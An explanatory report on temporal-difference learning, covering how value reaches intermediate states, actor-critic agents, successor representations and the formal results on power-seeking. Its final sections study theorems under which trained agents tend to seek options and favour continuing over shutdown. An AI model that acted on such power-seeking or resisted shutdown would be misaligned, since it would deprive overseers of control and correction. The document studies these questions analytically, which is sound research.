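# How temporal-difference learning assigns value to intermediate states, and what the trained policy comes to pursue

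## Reward, value, and the question about states on the way to reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Everything the agent interacts with is its environment. Nobody shows the agent the right actions, so it tries different ones, the environment gives a reward or doesn't, and the learning method makes the actions that went well more likely. The hard part is that a reward can come long after the actions that led to it. A chess player may win on move forty because of something that happened on move twelve, and the win by itself does not identify move twelve as the cause.

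Temporal-difference learning handles delayed reward by keeping a running estimate of how much reward tends to follow each situation and correcting each estimate against the estimate for the next situation. In *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia* (1995), Barto traces the idea to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program and Richard Sutton's 1984 doctoral work. Once the estimates are good, the agent can learn whether a move helped without waiting for the end of the game.

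As a side effect, temporal-difference learning assigns high values to states that give no reward themselves, such as having a full battery or a stock of supplies, because reward tends to follow them. It is not obvious what these values represent. They may only record that a full battery helps the agent get reward, or training may leave the agent pursuing full batteries for their own sake, even after they stop being useful.

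### Reward and value

This report uses the vocabulary of the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* by Sutton and Barto (2018). A state is the situation the agent is in at a given step, and an action is something it can do there. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, such as a 90% chance of turning left in a particular state. After each action, the environment produces a new state and a single number, the reward. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end.

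The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step onward, with later rewards counting for less. How much less depends on the discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it arrives on the next step, 0.9 if it arrives a step later, and 0.81 a step after that. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of the textbook, writes the return from step t as

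G(t) = R(t+1) + γR(t+2) + γ²R(t+3) + …

which is the same thing as the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step. The value of a state, V(s), is the return an agent can expect from that state if it goes on following its policy.

Reward and value differ even in a very small world. An episode begins at Start, which leads to a Depot, which leads to a Goal. Entering the Goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. All other rewards are 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. The values are easiest to find by working backwards. Nothing follows the Goal, so its value is 0. Moving from the Depot to the Goal gives a reward of 1, so V(Depot) = 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. Moving from Start to the Depot gives no reward but leads to a state with a value of 1, so V(Start) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

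| State | Reward for entering it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none (the episode begins here) | 0.9 |
| Depot | 0 | 1 |
| Goal | 1 | 0 |

Value covers only the reward still to come. The Goal is the only place in the table that gives reward, but its value is 0 because an agent that has entered it has already received that reward. The Depot has the highest value in this world even though it gives no reward itself. It is an intermediate state, which means that it tends to come before reward.

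A state's value can be lower or higher than the immediate reward for leaving it. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives an example with the same discount factor, in which an agent moves at random on a five-by-five grid. Leaving one special square gives a reward of 10, but the square's value is only 8.8, because the agent lands near an edge where bumping into the wall brings a penalty of 1. Leaving another special square gives a reward of 5, but its value is 5.3, because the agent lands on a square with better prospects.

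Value also depends on the policy. Suppose an agent at the Depot went on to the Goal only half the time, and otherwise left the road and ended the episode with no reward. The Depot would then be worth 0.5 and Start 0.45, although the reward at the Goal would be unchanged.

*Introduction*, the textbook's opening chapter, treats rewards as primary and values as predictions of reward, so without rewards there could be no values. The same passage recommends that an agent choose actions leading to states of highest value, not highest reward. These claims are compatible, though they can seem to conflict on a quick reading. The Depot's value derives entirely from predicted reward, and the agent should head there because of that value.

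The textbook does rule out rewarding the agent for reaching the Depot. In the example from *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, an agent rewarded for capturing chess pieces might find a way to capture them even if it loses the game. Rewarding captures makes them part of the task, whereas a value estimate only reflects that captures have tended to come before wins, and further learning will lower it if that stops being true.

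### The actor and the critic

Many agents learn the policy and the value estimates as two separate functions, called the actor and the critic. During training, the critic's estimates make up for the scarcity of reward. In the depot world, an actor that learned only from immediate reward would learn something at the Depot but nothing at Start, because the move out of Start is never rewarded.

In the remedy Barto describes, the actor learns at each step from the change in the critic's prediction of future reward, together with any reward that has just arrived. An action that turns out better than the critic predicted becomes more likely in the state where it was taken, one that turns out worse becomes less likely, and one that matches the prediction stays as likely as before. Arriving at the Depot brings no reward, but early in training it raises the critic's prediction, and that rise is enough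 to strengthen the move from Start. The actor can therefore learn a policy that does well in the long run from immediate signals alone.

Barto also remarks that this sort of prediction is a kind of recollection. The critic's value estimate for the Depot is high because the Goal has followed the Depot in the past. The critic does not work out a route from one to the other. A cached value is a stored estimate like this, which the agent looks up instead of recomputing from a model of what follows.

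The two functions part company when training ends. The policy is enough by itself to determine behaviour, as *Introduction* points out, and in the basic actor–critic design the critic's output enters only the learning rule. Once learning stops, nothing calls on it. The finished agent goes to the Depot because its actor gives that move a high probability, and the number 1 plays no part in the choice. (This is not true of every agent. Some choose by looking up learned values at the moment of acting, and an agent that goes on learning still needs its critic.)

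### Means, ends and habits

Money is the usual example of something valuable for what it leads to, but writers have drawn opposite conclusions from it. Sutton and Barto cite money as a conditioned reinforcer, which strengthens behaviour because it has come to predict something else. They write that its worth "derives solely from what is predicted by having it", and they compare it to the critic's estimates, which reinforce the actor in the same way. In the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill also began from the thought that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of pebbles. But he concluded that, by association with what it buys, money "comes to be desired for itself".

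To reconcile this with his view that happiness is the only thing anyone ultimately desires, Mill said that money becomes part of the happiness of those who love it. G. E. Moore, in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), called the admission a glaring contradiction, but he was criticizing Mill's consistency, not disputing his description of misers.

Both morals can be right, but about different people or about one person at different times. Suppose a government announces that a banknote will buy nothing from tomorrow. If the notes have only instrumental value for someone, meaning the worth a thing has because of what it leads to, that person stops collecting them on hearing the news. Someone with a terminal preference, a disposition to seek a thing for its own sake, understands the news and keeps collecting. A third person keeps pocketing the notes out of habit until enough shopkeepers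 have refused them. This person has a de facto terminal preference, which is a disposition to keep seeking a state after it has stopped leading to reward, for as long as no further learning corrects the disposition.

While someone still habitually pockets banknotes, watching them will not show whether they are acting from habit or from a terminal preference for the notes. That becomes clear when the person learns that the notes are worthless and has a chance to adjust. An agent that has permanently stopped learning never gets that chance, so its de facto preference may last as long as the agent does.

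In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Allport (1937) argued that such shifts are the normal course of human motivation. His miser learned thrift out of dire necessity and still hoards long after it has passed. His sailor went to sea for a living, became a wealthy banker, and still craves the sea. A businessman who has been secure for years works himself into ill health, and sometimes back into poverty, to carry on with his plans. In each case, Allport held, the motive's tie to its origin is historical and no longer functional.

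Much of this is anecdote that Allport offers as common sense, and it conflates terminal preferences with merely de facto ones. The businessman presumably knows that he is rich, so his preference looks terminal. The rats in Allport's survey are harder to classify. They learned a habit only under a pressure such as hunger, and often kept performing it when full. Allport also grants that an ordinary conditioned reflex dies out if the food stops coming, as a merely de facto preference does once learning acts on it.

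### Three places a preference could sit

Whether a trained agent prefers the Depot depends on which part of the agent the question is about. Suppose Start also has an exit to a Stall, where entering gives a reward of 0.2 and ends the episode. The route through the Depot has a value of 0.9, so a well-trained actor takes it nearly every time. If all learning stops and the road from the Depot to the Goal then closes, the Depot leads nowhere, and the best an agent can do is go to the Stall for 0.2.

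One candidate for a preference is the critic's value estimate, which is still 1 even though that is no longer correct. Its being incorrect is a reason not to call it a preference, since a preference, such as a liking for tea, can't be accurate or inaccurate. If the critic is no longer used, the outdated estimate also has no effect on behaviour.

The frozen actor still takes the Depot road and collects 0 when it could have had 0.2. By the definition above, it has a de facto terminal preference for the Depot, and would have one even if someone had deleted the critic. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Alex Turner, 2022), an essay about methods that adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the environment, defines a "reward optimizer" by its behaviour. Such an agent reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward, whether or not it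 represents reward explicitly. An agent meets the same standard for the Depot if it reliably picks the Depot without reward over reward without the Depot. This standard can be applied even to a table of probabilities, though some readers will feel that a table is too simple to have preferences.

"Reliably" here has to include cases where the Depot has moved. An agent that has only learned to turn left at Start will turn left wherever the Depot is. If someone moves the Depot to the right-hand road and the agent follows it there, we have a much stronger case for saying that it seeks the Depot.

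The remaining candidate is the objective of an agent that plans. A planner uses a model of its environment to predict where each course of action leads, and scores the results against some objective. If the objective is the reward and the model includes the closed road, the planner goes to the Stall without any retraining. If being at the Depot is itself part of the objective, and counts for more than 0.2, the planner goes to the Depot even though the road ends there in its model. This is a terminal preference in the strict sense, which requires that the preference persist when the agent knows the state leads to nothing further. A planner can store that knowledge in its model.

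*Terminal Value* (JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek, 2014) cautions that the notion of a terminal value does not usefully apply to every AI, and one of its own examples supports this. A simple chess program maximises the value of its pieces three turns ahead. The article classes this as an instrumental value that serves the program's "implicit" terminal value of winning. But if the three-turn search is all there is, the program aims only at material. Winning is its programmers' goal and appears nowhere in the computation, so the program will take a rook now even if that loses the game ten moves later.

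The answer can therefore differ between a critic, an actor and a planner. The same training run can leave a critic with an outdated estimate and an actor with a habit of going to the Depot, while a planner in the same world, with only the reward as its objective, goes there only when doing so helps it get reward. A finding about one of them does not carry over to the others without further argument. High values in a critic do not establish that the finished policy seeks those states for their own sake, and the fact that those values are only estimates does not establish that the policy will stop seeking the states when they are no longer useful.

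In the original world, where the road is open, an agent that visits the Depot as a means and one that visits it as an end take the same road and collect the same return, 0.9 from Start. If the agent could linger at the Depot, one extra step there would cut that return to 0.81, and training would discourage it. But training on reward doesn't discourage a preference that never reduces reward. The difference between the two agents matters once the resource stops helping. An agent that gathers fuel or money only as a means stops when it has enough for the task or when the task is over, while one that seeks them as ends has no reason to stop at either point and may keep gathering even when this interferes with the task.

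## How temporal-difference updates carry value back to earlier states

In the depot example, the values of 1 for the Depot and 0.9 for Start came from working backwards along a known route. A learning agent does not know the route in advance, so it starts with arbitrary estimates and corrects them from the steps it takes. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, illustrates temporal-difference learning with a forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. Suppose the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. The conventional method waits until Saturday to compare every forecast with the weather, whereas a temporal-difference method raises the forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast exists.

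### The update

Because each return contains the return from the next step, correct values have to agree with their neighbours: on average, the value of a state must equal the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state. Barto derives the learning rule from this consistency condition. When the agent leaves state s, receives reward r and enters state s′, the amount by which its estimates violate the condition is the temporal-difference (TD) error:

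δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The agent then corrects the estimate for the state it has just left by a fraction α of the error, where α is the step size:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

This is the simplest temporal-difference method, TD(0). It moves V(s) towards a target, r + γV(s′), that itself contains an estimate, which is called bootstrapping. Early in training both estimates are wrong, but Barto argues that the target tends to be more accurate than the estimate it corrects, because it also includes a reward the agent has actually received. He calls this "the blind being led by the slightly less blind". Sutton proved that, with a small enough step size, the expected estimates converge to the correct values for processes that always end and in which the next state depends only on the present one.

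In the depot example, let the step size be 0.5 and all estimates start at 0. The Goal's value stays at 0 throughout. In the first episode, the move from Start to the Depot gives no reward and leads to a state with an estimate of 0, so the error is 0 and V(Start) does not change. The move from the Depot to the Goal gives a reward of 1, so the error is 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1 and V(Depot) rises to 0.5.

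In the second episode, the move from Start leads to Depot, which has an estimate of 0.5. The error is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, which raises V(Start) to 0.225. V(Depot) then rises to 0.75. In the third episode, the error at Start is 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.225 = 0.45 again, so V(Start) reaches 0.45, and V(Depot) reaches 0.875. After ten episodes the estimates are about 0.89 and 0.999, close to the correct 0.9 and 1.

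V(Start) did not change in the first episode, even though the agent collected the reward. TD(0) updates only the estimate for the state the agent has just left, and when the agent left Start, the Depot's estimate was still 0. Value would take more episodes to reach the start of a longer path. If a Gate came before Start, its estimate would first change in the third episode. The prediction errors also spread backward, as Barto describes for an animal that gets food at the end of a sequence of actions. They appear first at the moment of reward, then at earlier steps as well, and disappear once the predictions are right.

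Only the reward and the fixed value at the end tie these estimates to anything outside themselves. If there were no reward anywhere and the Goal's value were free to vary, estimates of 10 for the Goal, 9 for the Depot and 8.1 for Start would still satisfy the consistency condition. Sutton points out a similar gap in Samuel's checkers program, which adjusted each position's score towards the score of the next but never adjusted the final position's score to the result of the game. A function that gave every position the same score would have needed no adjustment. Samuel added a fixed term for the difference in pieces to discourage such functions, although the adjustable terms could still cancel it. He also reported that the program sometimes got worse as it played against itself, and Sutton suggests that it may have drifted into evaluations that had little to do with winning. The program still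 eventually played well enough to rival human masters.

### Whole returns and multi-step targets

Monte Carlo estimation instead waits until the end of the episode and moves each estimate towards the return that followed. The return from Start in the first episode is 0.9, so with the same step size V(Start) goes straight to 0.45.

Multi-step targets lie between the two methods, using several real rewards before an estimate. A two-step target for Start is the first reward, plus 0.9 times the second, plus 0.81 times the estimate for the state after that, or 0 + 0.9 + 0 = 0.9. This equals the Monte Carlo target because this world is so short.

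TD(λ), which Sutton introduced in the same paper, speeds up learning by spreading each error over the states the agent visited earlier. A state visited k steps earlier gets a share of the correction equal to (γλ)^k, where λ (lambda) is a number from 0 to 1. (Sutton first states the rule without discounting, where the share is λ^k.) With λ = 0.5, the error of 1 at the Depot in the first episode also raises V(Start), by 0.5 × 0.45 × 1 = 0.225. Setting λ to 0 gives TD(0), and 1 gives the Monte Carlo result.

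| Episodes completed | V(Depot), every method | V(Start), TD(0) | V(Start), λ = 0.5 | V(Start), Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.225 | 0.45 | 0.675 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.45 | 0.619 | 0.788 |

Monte Carlo looks best here because nothing in the depot world is random. Sutton compared the methods on a random walk along a row of five positions with an exit at each end. The walk started in the middle and moved left or right with equal chance, and the task was to predict the probability of leaving on the right. He built 100 training sets of ten walks each. When the learners trained repeatedly on their ten walks until the estimates settled, λ = 0 was the most accurate and λ = 1 the least. After a single pass, λ = 1 was still the worst, but the best setting was around 0.3. Sutton attributes the weaker single-pass result for λ = 0 partly to its slowness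 in passing predictions back. Working through each episode in reverse order would also fix this slowness and would give Start its 0.225 in the first episode, but the agent would have to store the episode and wait for it to finish.

An estimate can be a better target than the real outcome. Sutton illustrates this with a board game. A player knows from long experience that a certain position loses 90% of the time. In one game, a new position leads to this bad one, but the player wins by luck. Monte Carlo scores the new position as a win because the only game that included it ended in a win. TD(0) scores it as bad because it led to a position that usually loses, and this score is much more likely to be right.

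*The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* (Greydanus and Olah, 2019) puts this more generally. Monte Carlo averages over the trajectories the agent took, while TD learning also includes those it could have taken by switching between trajectories where they cross. TD estimates therefore usually average over more paths and are less noisy.

### What the stored number leaves out

Combining paths in this way discards information about where a value came from. Sutton gives a case where this does harm. Suppose the player usually loses from the bad position but always wins after reaching it from the new one. TD(0) will still tend to score the new position as bad.

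The same can happen at the Depot if half the episodes begin at a Yard that also leads there. In this example, trips from Start always reach the Goal and trips from the Yard never do, because their cargo differs in a way the agent cannot observe. With a small step size, V(Depot) settles near 0.5, and TD(0) gives both Start and the Yard a value of about 0.45. Monte Carlo would find the correct values, which are 0.9 for Start and 0 for the Yard.

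V(Start) also does not identify the reward that produced it. It is 0.9 in the original example, where the Goal gives a reward of 1 and the Depot matters only as a means of getting there. It would also be 0.9 if the Goal gave no reward and the designer rewarded the agent directly with 0.9 for arriving at the Depot. V(Depot) does differ between the two cases, at 1 and 0, but it has the same limitation, because a value of 1 could come from one reward or from two unrelated rewards that add up to 1.

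The number also doesn't identify the policy. The Depot has a value of 0.5 for an agent that goes on to the Goal only half the time, but it would have the same value for an agent that always went on to a Goal with a reward of 0.5. Barto notes that the estimates assume a fixed policy, although the purpose of reinforcement learning is to change it. Some methods, such as Q-learning, estimate the total reward from the best available actions instead of from the current policy, but they still store only that total.

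A state's value can also be a poor measure of its usefulness, because temporal-difference methods assign credit purely by order in time. Sutton contrasts them with John Holland's bucket brigade, in which a rule earns credit from the later rules it triggered. If the road to the Goal passes a lamp-post, being at the lamp-post acquires a high value because reward follows. That value is a correct prediction, but removing the lamp-post would not change the reward. A high value therefore shows that a state tends to come before reward under the current policy, but not whether the state helps bring the reward about.

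### When the reward disappears

Suppose training has converged, with V(Depot) at 1 and V(Start) at 0.9, and the Goal then stops giving a reward. The agent keeps following the same road and learning with a step size of 0.5.

In the first new episode, the move from Start leads to Depot, which has an estimate of 1. The error is 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, so V(Start) stays at 0.9. There is no reward at the Goal, so the error there is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and V(Depot) falls to 0.5. In the second episode, the error at Start is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.45, which lowers V(Start) to 0.675, while V(Depot) falls to 0.25. The estimates fall in the same pattern as they rose, with Start again one episode behind Depot. After ten episodes, V(Start) is about 0.01 and V(Depot) is about 0.001.

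At the end of the first new episode, the agent has been to the Goal and received nothing, but its estimate for Start is still 0.9. A larger step size would not help, because even with a step size of 1, V(Depot) would drop to 0 at once and V(Start) would stay at 0.9. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) makes the general point that this limitation is categorical and unrelated to the speed of learning. An agent with only cached values generally has to travel from the earlier state to the changed one before the earlier state's estimate can respond. Experiments that devalue an animal's food rely on the same limitation. TD(λ) shortens the delay, since with λ = 1 V(Start) would fall to 0.45 in the first new episode, but the agent must still make the trip.

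This pattern fits a stored prediction much better than a preference for the Depot itself. Nothing in the update preserves the old value, so ordinary experience erases it as long as the agent keeps learning and visiting. If the agent stopped visiting after two disappointing trips, V(Depot) would remain at 0.25 for as long as the agent stayed away.

### Storing future states separately from rewards

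The delay at Start comes from storing a total in which the reward and the route to it are already combined. Since the return is a sum of discounted rewards, and each reward depends on the state the agent enters, it is possible to regroup the sum by state:

V(s) = Σ M(s, j) × R(j)

R(j) is the reward for entering state j. M(s, j) is the expected number of future entries into j when starting from s, with later entries discounted. *Reward Bases* derives the equivalent matrix formula by the same regrouping. The table of M values is the successor representation, and Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, showed that temporal-difference methods can learn it. (The usual definition also counts the present state, because it attaches rewards to being in a state. Counting only later entries fits the depot example, where reward comes on arrival.)

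| Starting from | Entries into the Depot | Entries into the Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.9 |
| Depot | 0 | 1 |

With rewards of 0 for the Depot and 1 for the Goal, V(Start) is 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, as before. To learn the table, the agent applies the TD update once for each column, using "entered this state" in place of the reward. The Goal column therefore equals the value function of a world where entering the Goal gives a reward of 1.

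A change in reward now needs only one correction. If the agent is told that the reward at Goal is now 0, it replaces R(Goal), and V(Depot) and V(Start) immediately become 0. If it instead learns from experience and moves R(Goal) halfway towards the observed reward on each visit, R(Goal) is 0.5 after the first visit, which makes V(Depot) 0.5 and V(Start) 0.45. TD(0) would have left V(Start) at 0.9 after that visit.

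When the route changes instead of the reward, the successor representation has the same problem that TD(0) has with outdated rewards. Suppose the Goal still gives a reward of 1, but the road to it from the Depot closes. After being placed at the Depot repeatedly, the agent learns that the Depot no longer leads to the Goal, so M(Depot, Goal) falls to 0. M(Start, Goal) stays at 0.9 because no trip from Start has corrected it, so V(Start) also stays at 0.9.

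Russek and colleagues simulated both kinds of change in grid mazes. In the reward task, the agent first explored at random without reward. They then placed it directly at a rewarded location, so it never experienced a path leading to the reward. On its first test from the starting point, the agent with the successor representation had values that gave the shortest path. An agent with ordinary cached values failed, even though it could look one step ahead. In the detour task, the agent with the successor representation learned a route, which a barrier then blocked. It learned about the barrier only from the neighbouring square. When it returned to the start, its values still directed it towards the barrier, while a planner with a model of single steps chose the detour. None of the parameter settings they tried turned such a failure into a success. They then proposed agents that rebuild the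 table from a one-step model at the moment of choice, or that update it by replaying past experience, both of which require extra computation.

The values in the table are also specific to the policy the agent followed while learning them. In the version of the world with a Stall, an agent that always takes the Depot road has an entry of 0 for the Stall. If the Stall's reward rises from 0.2 to 5, V(Start) remains 0.9, which is correct for the old policy but does not show that a much better one exists. People also have difficulty revising their choices after changes in transitions or policy, according to experiments cited in *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*.

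A separate count for every state becomes impractical in large worlds. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2017), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, count features of what happens instead. They write the reward for a step as a weighted sum of its features, φ·w, and learn the expected discounted total of each feature, ψ, after taking action a in state s. The value of the action is then

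Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·w

One of their examples is a producer with a stable production line and changing prices. When prices change, only the weights w need updating.

Barreto and colleagues also partly address the dependence on old policies. An agent that has learned several policies can re-evaluate each of them under the new weights and, in each state, take the action with the highest value under any of them. If the estimates are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as every old policy. How far it can fall short of the best possible policy depends on how much the new weights differ from the closest ones the agent has trained on. This all assumes that the environment's transitions have not changed.

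Successor features also preserve some information about where a value comes from, which the value alone leaves out. Suppose one feature records arriving at the Depot and another records arriving at the Goal. The road from Start then has expected feature totals of 1 and 0.9. With weights of 0 and 1, its value is 0.9 and comes entirely from the Goal. With weights of 0.9 and 0, its value is still 0.9 but comes entirely from the Depot. An observer who knows the weights could therefore tell whether the estimate counts reward at the Depot itself or reward that the Depot leads to.

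The agent's behaviour may not adjust as quickly as its values. Tsurumi and Morita (2025), in *A neural network model combining the successor representation and actor-critic methods*, simulated agents that used the successor representation in the critic, the actor or both. On an open grid with a reward in the far corner, using it in the actor sped up learning, while using it in the critic had a comparatively small effect.

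The depot example shows how an up-to-date critic can leave an actor unchanged. Suppose only the critic uses the successor representation, and it learns that the reward at the Goal is now 0. Its values for Start and the Depot both fall to 0, so the move from Start to the Depot has an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, which doesn't make the actor any less likely to take that road. The actor's policy will change only if it happens to try the Stall and receives a reward of 0.2 when the critic predicted 0. The slower TD(0) critic would have produced an error of −0.45 at Start in the second episode, which would have directly reduced the probability of the move to the Depot.

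## Why states rich in resources or options get high values

In the depot example, the Depot has value only because it leads to a single Goal. Most resources, such as fuel or money, can lead to many outcomes, and the best outcome differs from one occasion to the next. An agent that holds such a resource can wait to see which outcome gives the most reward and then choose it, which tends to earn more reward than committing to any one outcome in advance.

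### The best of several outcomes

Suppose two roads of equal length leave Start. One leads to the Lane, which has one exit, and the other to the Depot, which now has three. Each exit ends the episode with a different outcome. The rewards for the four outcomes are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent knows all of them before it sets out.

From the Lane, the agent gets whatever the one outcome pays, which is 0.5 on average. From the Depot, it takes the highest of three rewards. The chance that all three fall below some number x is x³, so the highest reward has density 3x², and its average is

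∫₀¹ x · 3x² dx = 3/4

The best of n such rewards averages n/(n + 1), so a second exit adds about 0.17 to the average, a third adds 0.08 and a fourth adds 0.05.

The Depot road is also the right choice three times in four, because each outcome is equally likely to be the best and three of the four lie beyond the Depot. The extra exits don't help when the Lane's outcome is the best. For example, if the Lane's outcome gives a reward of 0.9 and the others give 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the agent should go to the Lane.

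The Depot's advantage depends on the set-up. If its three outcomes always gave the same reward as each other, or if the agent had to pick an exit without knowing the rewards, having a choice would gain nothing and the Depot's average would drop to 0.5. The advantage would also disappear if the Depot road were four steps longer, because discounting would multiply the Depot's average by 0.9⁴, giving about 0.49 against the Lane's 0.5.

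*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that if the environment, the objective and the history stay fixed, adding options cannot lower the best expected value an agent can attain. But acquiring a resource may take time, change the environment or provoke a response from others, and these drawbacks can outweigh the benefit.

The guarantee also covers only the best attainable value. Suppose the Depot's original exit still gives a reward of 1 and two new exits give 0. An agent that picks among the three at random has V(Depot) = 1/3, so the extra options lower the Depot's value early in training.

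### POWER and the symmetry theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, made this kind of averaging into a general measure. A reward function specifies the reward for every state, and the optimal value of a state is the return from the best policy for that reward function. They define POWER by averaging optimal value over a probability distribution of reward functions:

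POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function from the distribution, V\* is the optimal value under R, and E is the average over the distribution. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can't control. The factor in front stops the measure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

In their setting, an agent receives a reward for being in a state, and once it reaches a final state it stays there and collects that state's reward at every step. If the best outcome beyond the Depot has reward r, then V\* − R is γr + γ²r + …, which equals γr/(1 − γ). Multiplying this by the factor in front, (1 − γ)/γ, gives r. The Depot's POWER is therefore 0.75 and the Lane's is 0.5, whatever the discount factor.

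Since the formula removes any reward for being at the Depot itself, POWER measures only instrumental value.

POWER also depends on the distribution over reward functions. If every reward function in it rewarded only the Lane's outcome, the Lane would have more POWER than the Depot. To get a result that doesn't depend on one distribution, Turner and colleagues consider every way of rearranging the same rewards among the states. Suppose one outcome has a reward of 1 and everything else has a reward of 0. The rewarded outcome can be any of the four, and the Depot is the better state in three of those cases.

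The theorem requires the larger branch to contain a copy of the smaller one, meaning that swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every course the agent could follow from the smaller branch into one it could follow from the larger. Here, the Lane swaps with the Depot, and the Lane's outcome swaps with any one of the Depot's. When this condition holds, for any starting distribution, at least as many rearrangements give the larger branch more POWER as give it less. The proof uses the swap to pair each rearrangement that favours the Lane with a different one that favours the Depot.

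If the agent can reach each branch only by taking its road at Start, the road to the larger branch is optimal under at least as many rearrangements as the other road. Turner and colleagues also show that, for agents that maximise average reward over unlimited time, most reward functions favour avoiding a final state, such as "game over" in Pac-Man, when many other lasting outcomes are available. But they give an example in which seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions. This is possible because POWER is a mean, so a few reward functions with very high optimal values can raise it.

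### One reward or many

An ordinary critic learns from one reward function. If only the Goal gives reward, a well-trained critic assigns the Depot a value of 1 even when the Depot has twenty other exits. The extra exits would matter under other reward functions, but they add nothing to the value learned from this one.

Now suppose the rewards change from episode to episode. The actor receives them as input, the critic receives only the agent's position, and episodes begin at the Lane or the Depot at random. Once the actor has learned to take the best exit, the critic's estimates settle near 0.5 for the Lane and 0.75 for the Depot, which are their POWER values. The critic has learned a value for having options that holds across tasks. If the actor didn't receive the rewards either, both estimates would settle near 0.5. Varied training therefore gives the Depot a higher value across tasks only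 if the agent can find out which task it faces before it chooses an exit.

The value estimates also depend on how the agent reaches the Depot or the Lane. If every episode began at Start, a good actor would visit the Lane only when its outcome was the best of the four, and the Depot only when one of its outcomes was. The best of four outcomes averages 0.8, so both estimates would settle near 0.8, and the Depot would get no higher value for offering more options.

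Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) tested the single-reward case in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*. They used PPO, an actor–critic method, to train an agent to play Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe, and small rewards or penalties for changes in health. After training, they froze the critic and changed one part of a game state at a time.

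In one experiment, researchers took an early and a late moment from each of 10,000 episodes and swapped the agent's inventories. In 89.1% of episodes, the critic's estimate was lower with the late inventory at both moments, even though a late inventory usually holds more tools and materials. A critic that valued resources in general should have raised its estimate. The drop makes sense because each achievement gives reward only once, so a full inventory is a sign that the agent has already collected most of the available reward. The Goal in the depot example has a value of 0 for the same reason.

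The critic gave high values to resources when they could lead to more reward. For example, collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. In 95.6% of the 3,483 states tested, the critic's estimate was highest when the agent had the pickaxe and could see a diamond, rather than just one of these or neither. In 82.3% of states, the critic assigned the most value to nearby water when the agent was both thirsty and in poor health. The corresponding figure for nearby food and hunger was 83.2%.

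The critic's estimates did not always reflect how useful a state was, however. Collecting stone requires a wood pickaxe, yet Naderi and colleagues found that the critic usually gave a state with stone in view a lower value when the agent had the pickaxe than when it didn't. They attribute this to the critic relying heavily on inventory to measure progress. The results also come from a single training run, so another critic might rely on different cues.

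Evidence on the effect of varied training is less direct. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments with agents that learned to seek objects of particular colours and shapes in a maze. Agents trained on more distinct features later pursued more kinds of object. This fits the idea that varied training produces broader preferences, but the agents were trained to seek the objects themselves, rather than resources useful for reaching something else.

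### From optimal policies to trained ones

The theorem covers optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies in complex environments are rarely optimal and that designers don't choose reward functions at random. A count of rearranged rewards therefore does not directly give the probability that a trained agent will seek options.

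*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. A training process is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging its settings, such as the rewards for different items, reliably changes the result from the first set to the second. If each setting that leads to the smaller set has n distinct rearrangements that lead to the larger set, then at least n times as many settings favour the larger set. Many imperfect learners would meet the condition, though an agent that always chose the same action would not.

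Turner and Tadepalli's main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores rooms and collects items. Suppose an agent stays in the first room because a key there gives more reward than a sword elsewhere. The training process is retargetable if swapping the two rewards produces an agent that leaves to get the sword. DQN, an early deep reinforcement-learning method, was not retargetable because it explored too poorly to leave the first room under any of the item rewards considered. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable methods will be more retargetable because they can find and learn to reach more outcomes. Their semi-formal analysis of one game doesn't show how strong the tendency would be elsewhere.

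*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers all the goals under which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. Training does not constrain the rewards that such a goal assigns to states the agent never visited, so rearranging those rewards produces another goal that fits the training equally well.

They then place the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or continue to other unfamiliar states. Suppose it could keep returning to any of n of those states. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping the rewards for shutdown and any one of the n states produces a goal that favours continuing, because the agent can collect the larger reward repeatedly. Under their assumptions, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour continuing, which is three in four when n is 3.

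This partly answers the objection about training, but Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent has learned a goal and that every goal compatible with training is equally likely. They also assume non-negative rewards, a high discount factor and no route back to any state seen in training. The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal likelihood, because a learning method that favoured simple goals, or goals that treated similar states alike, could give a very different proportion.

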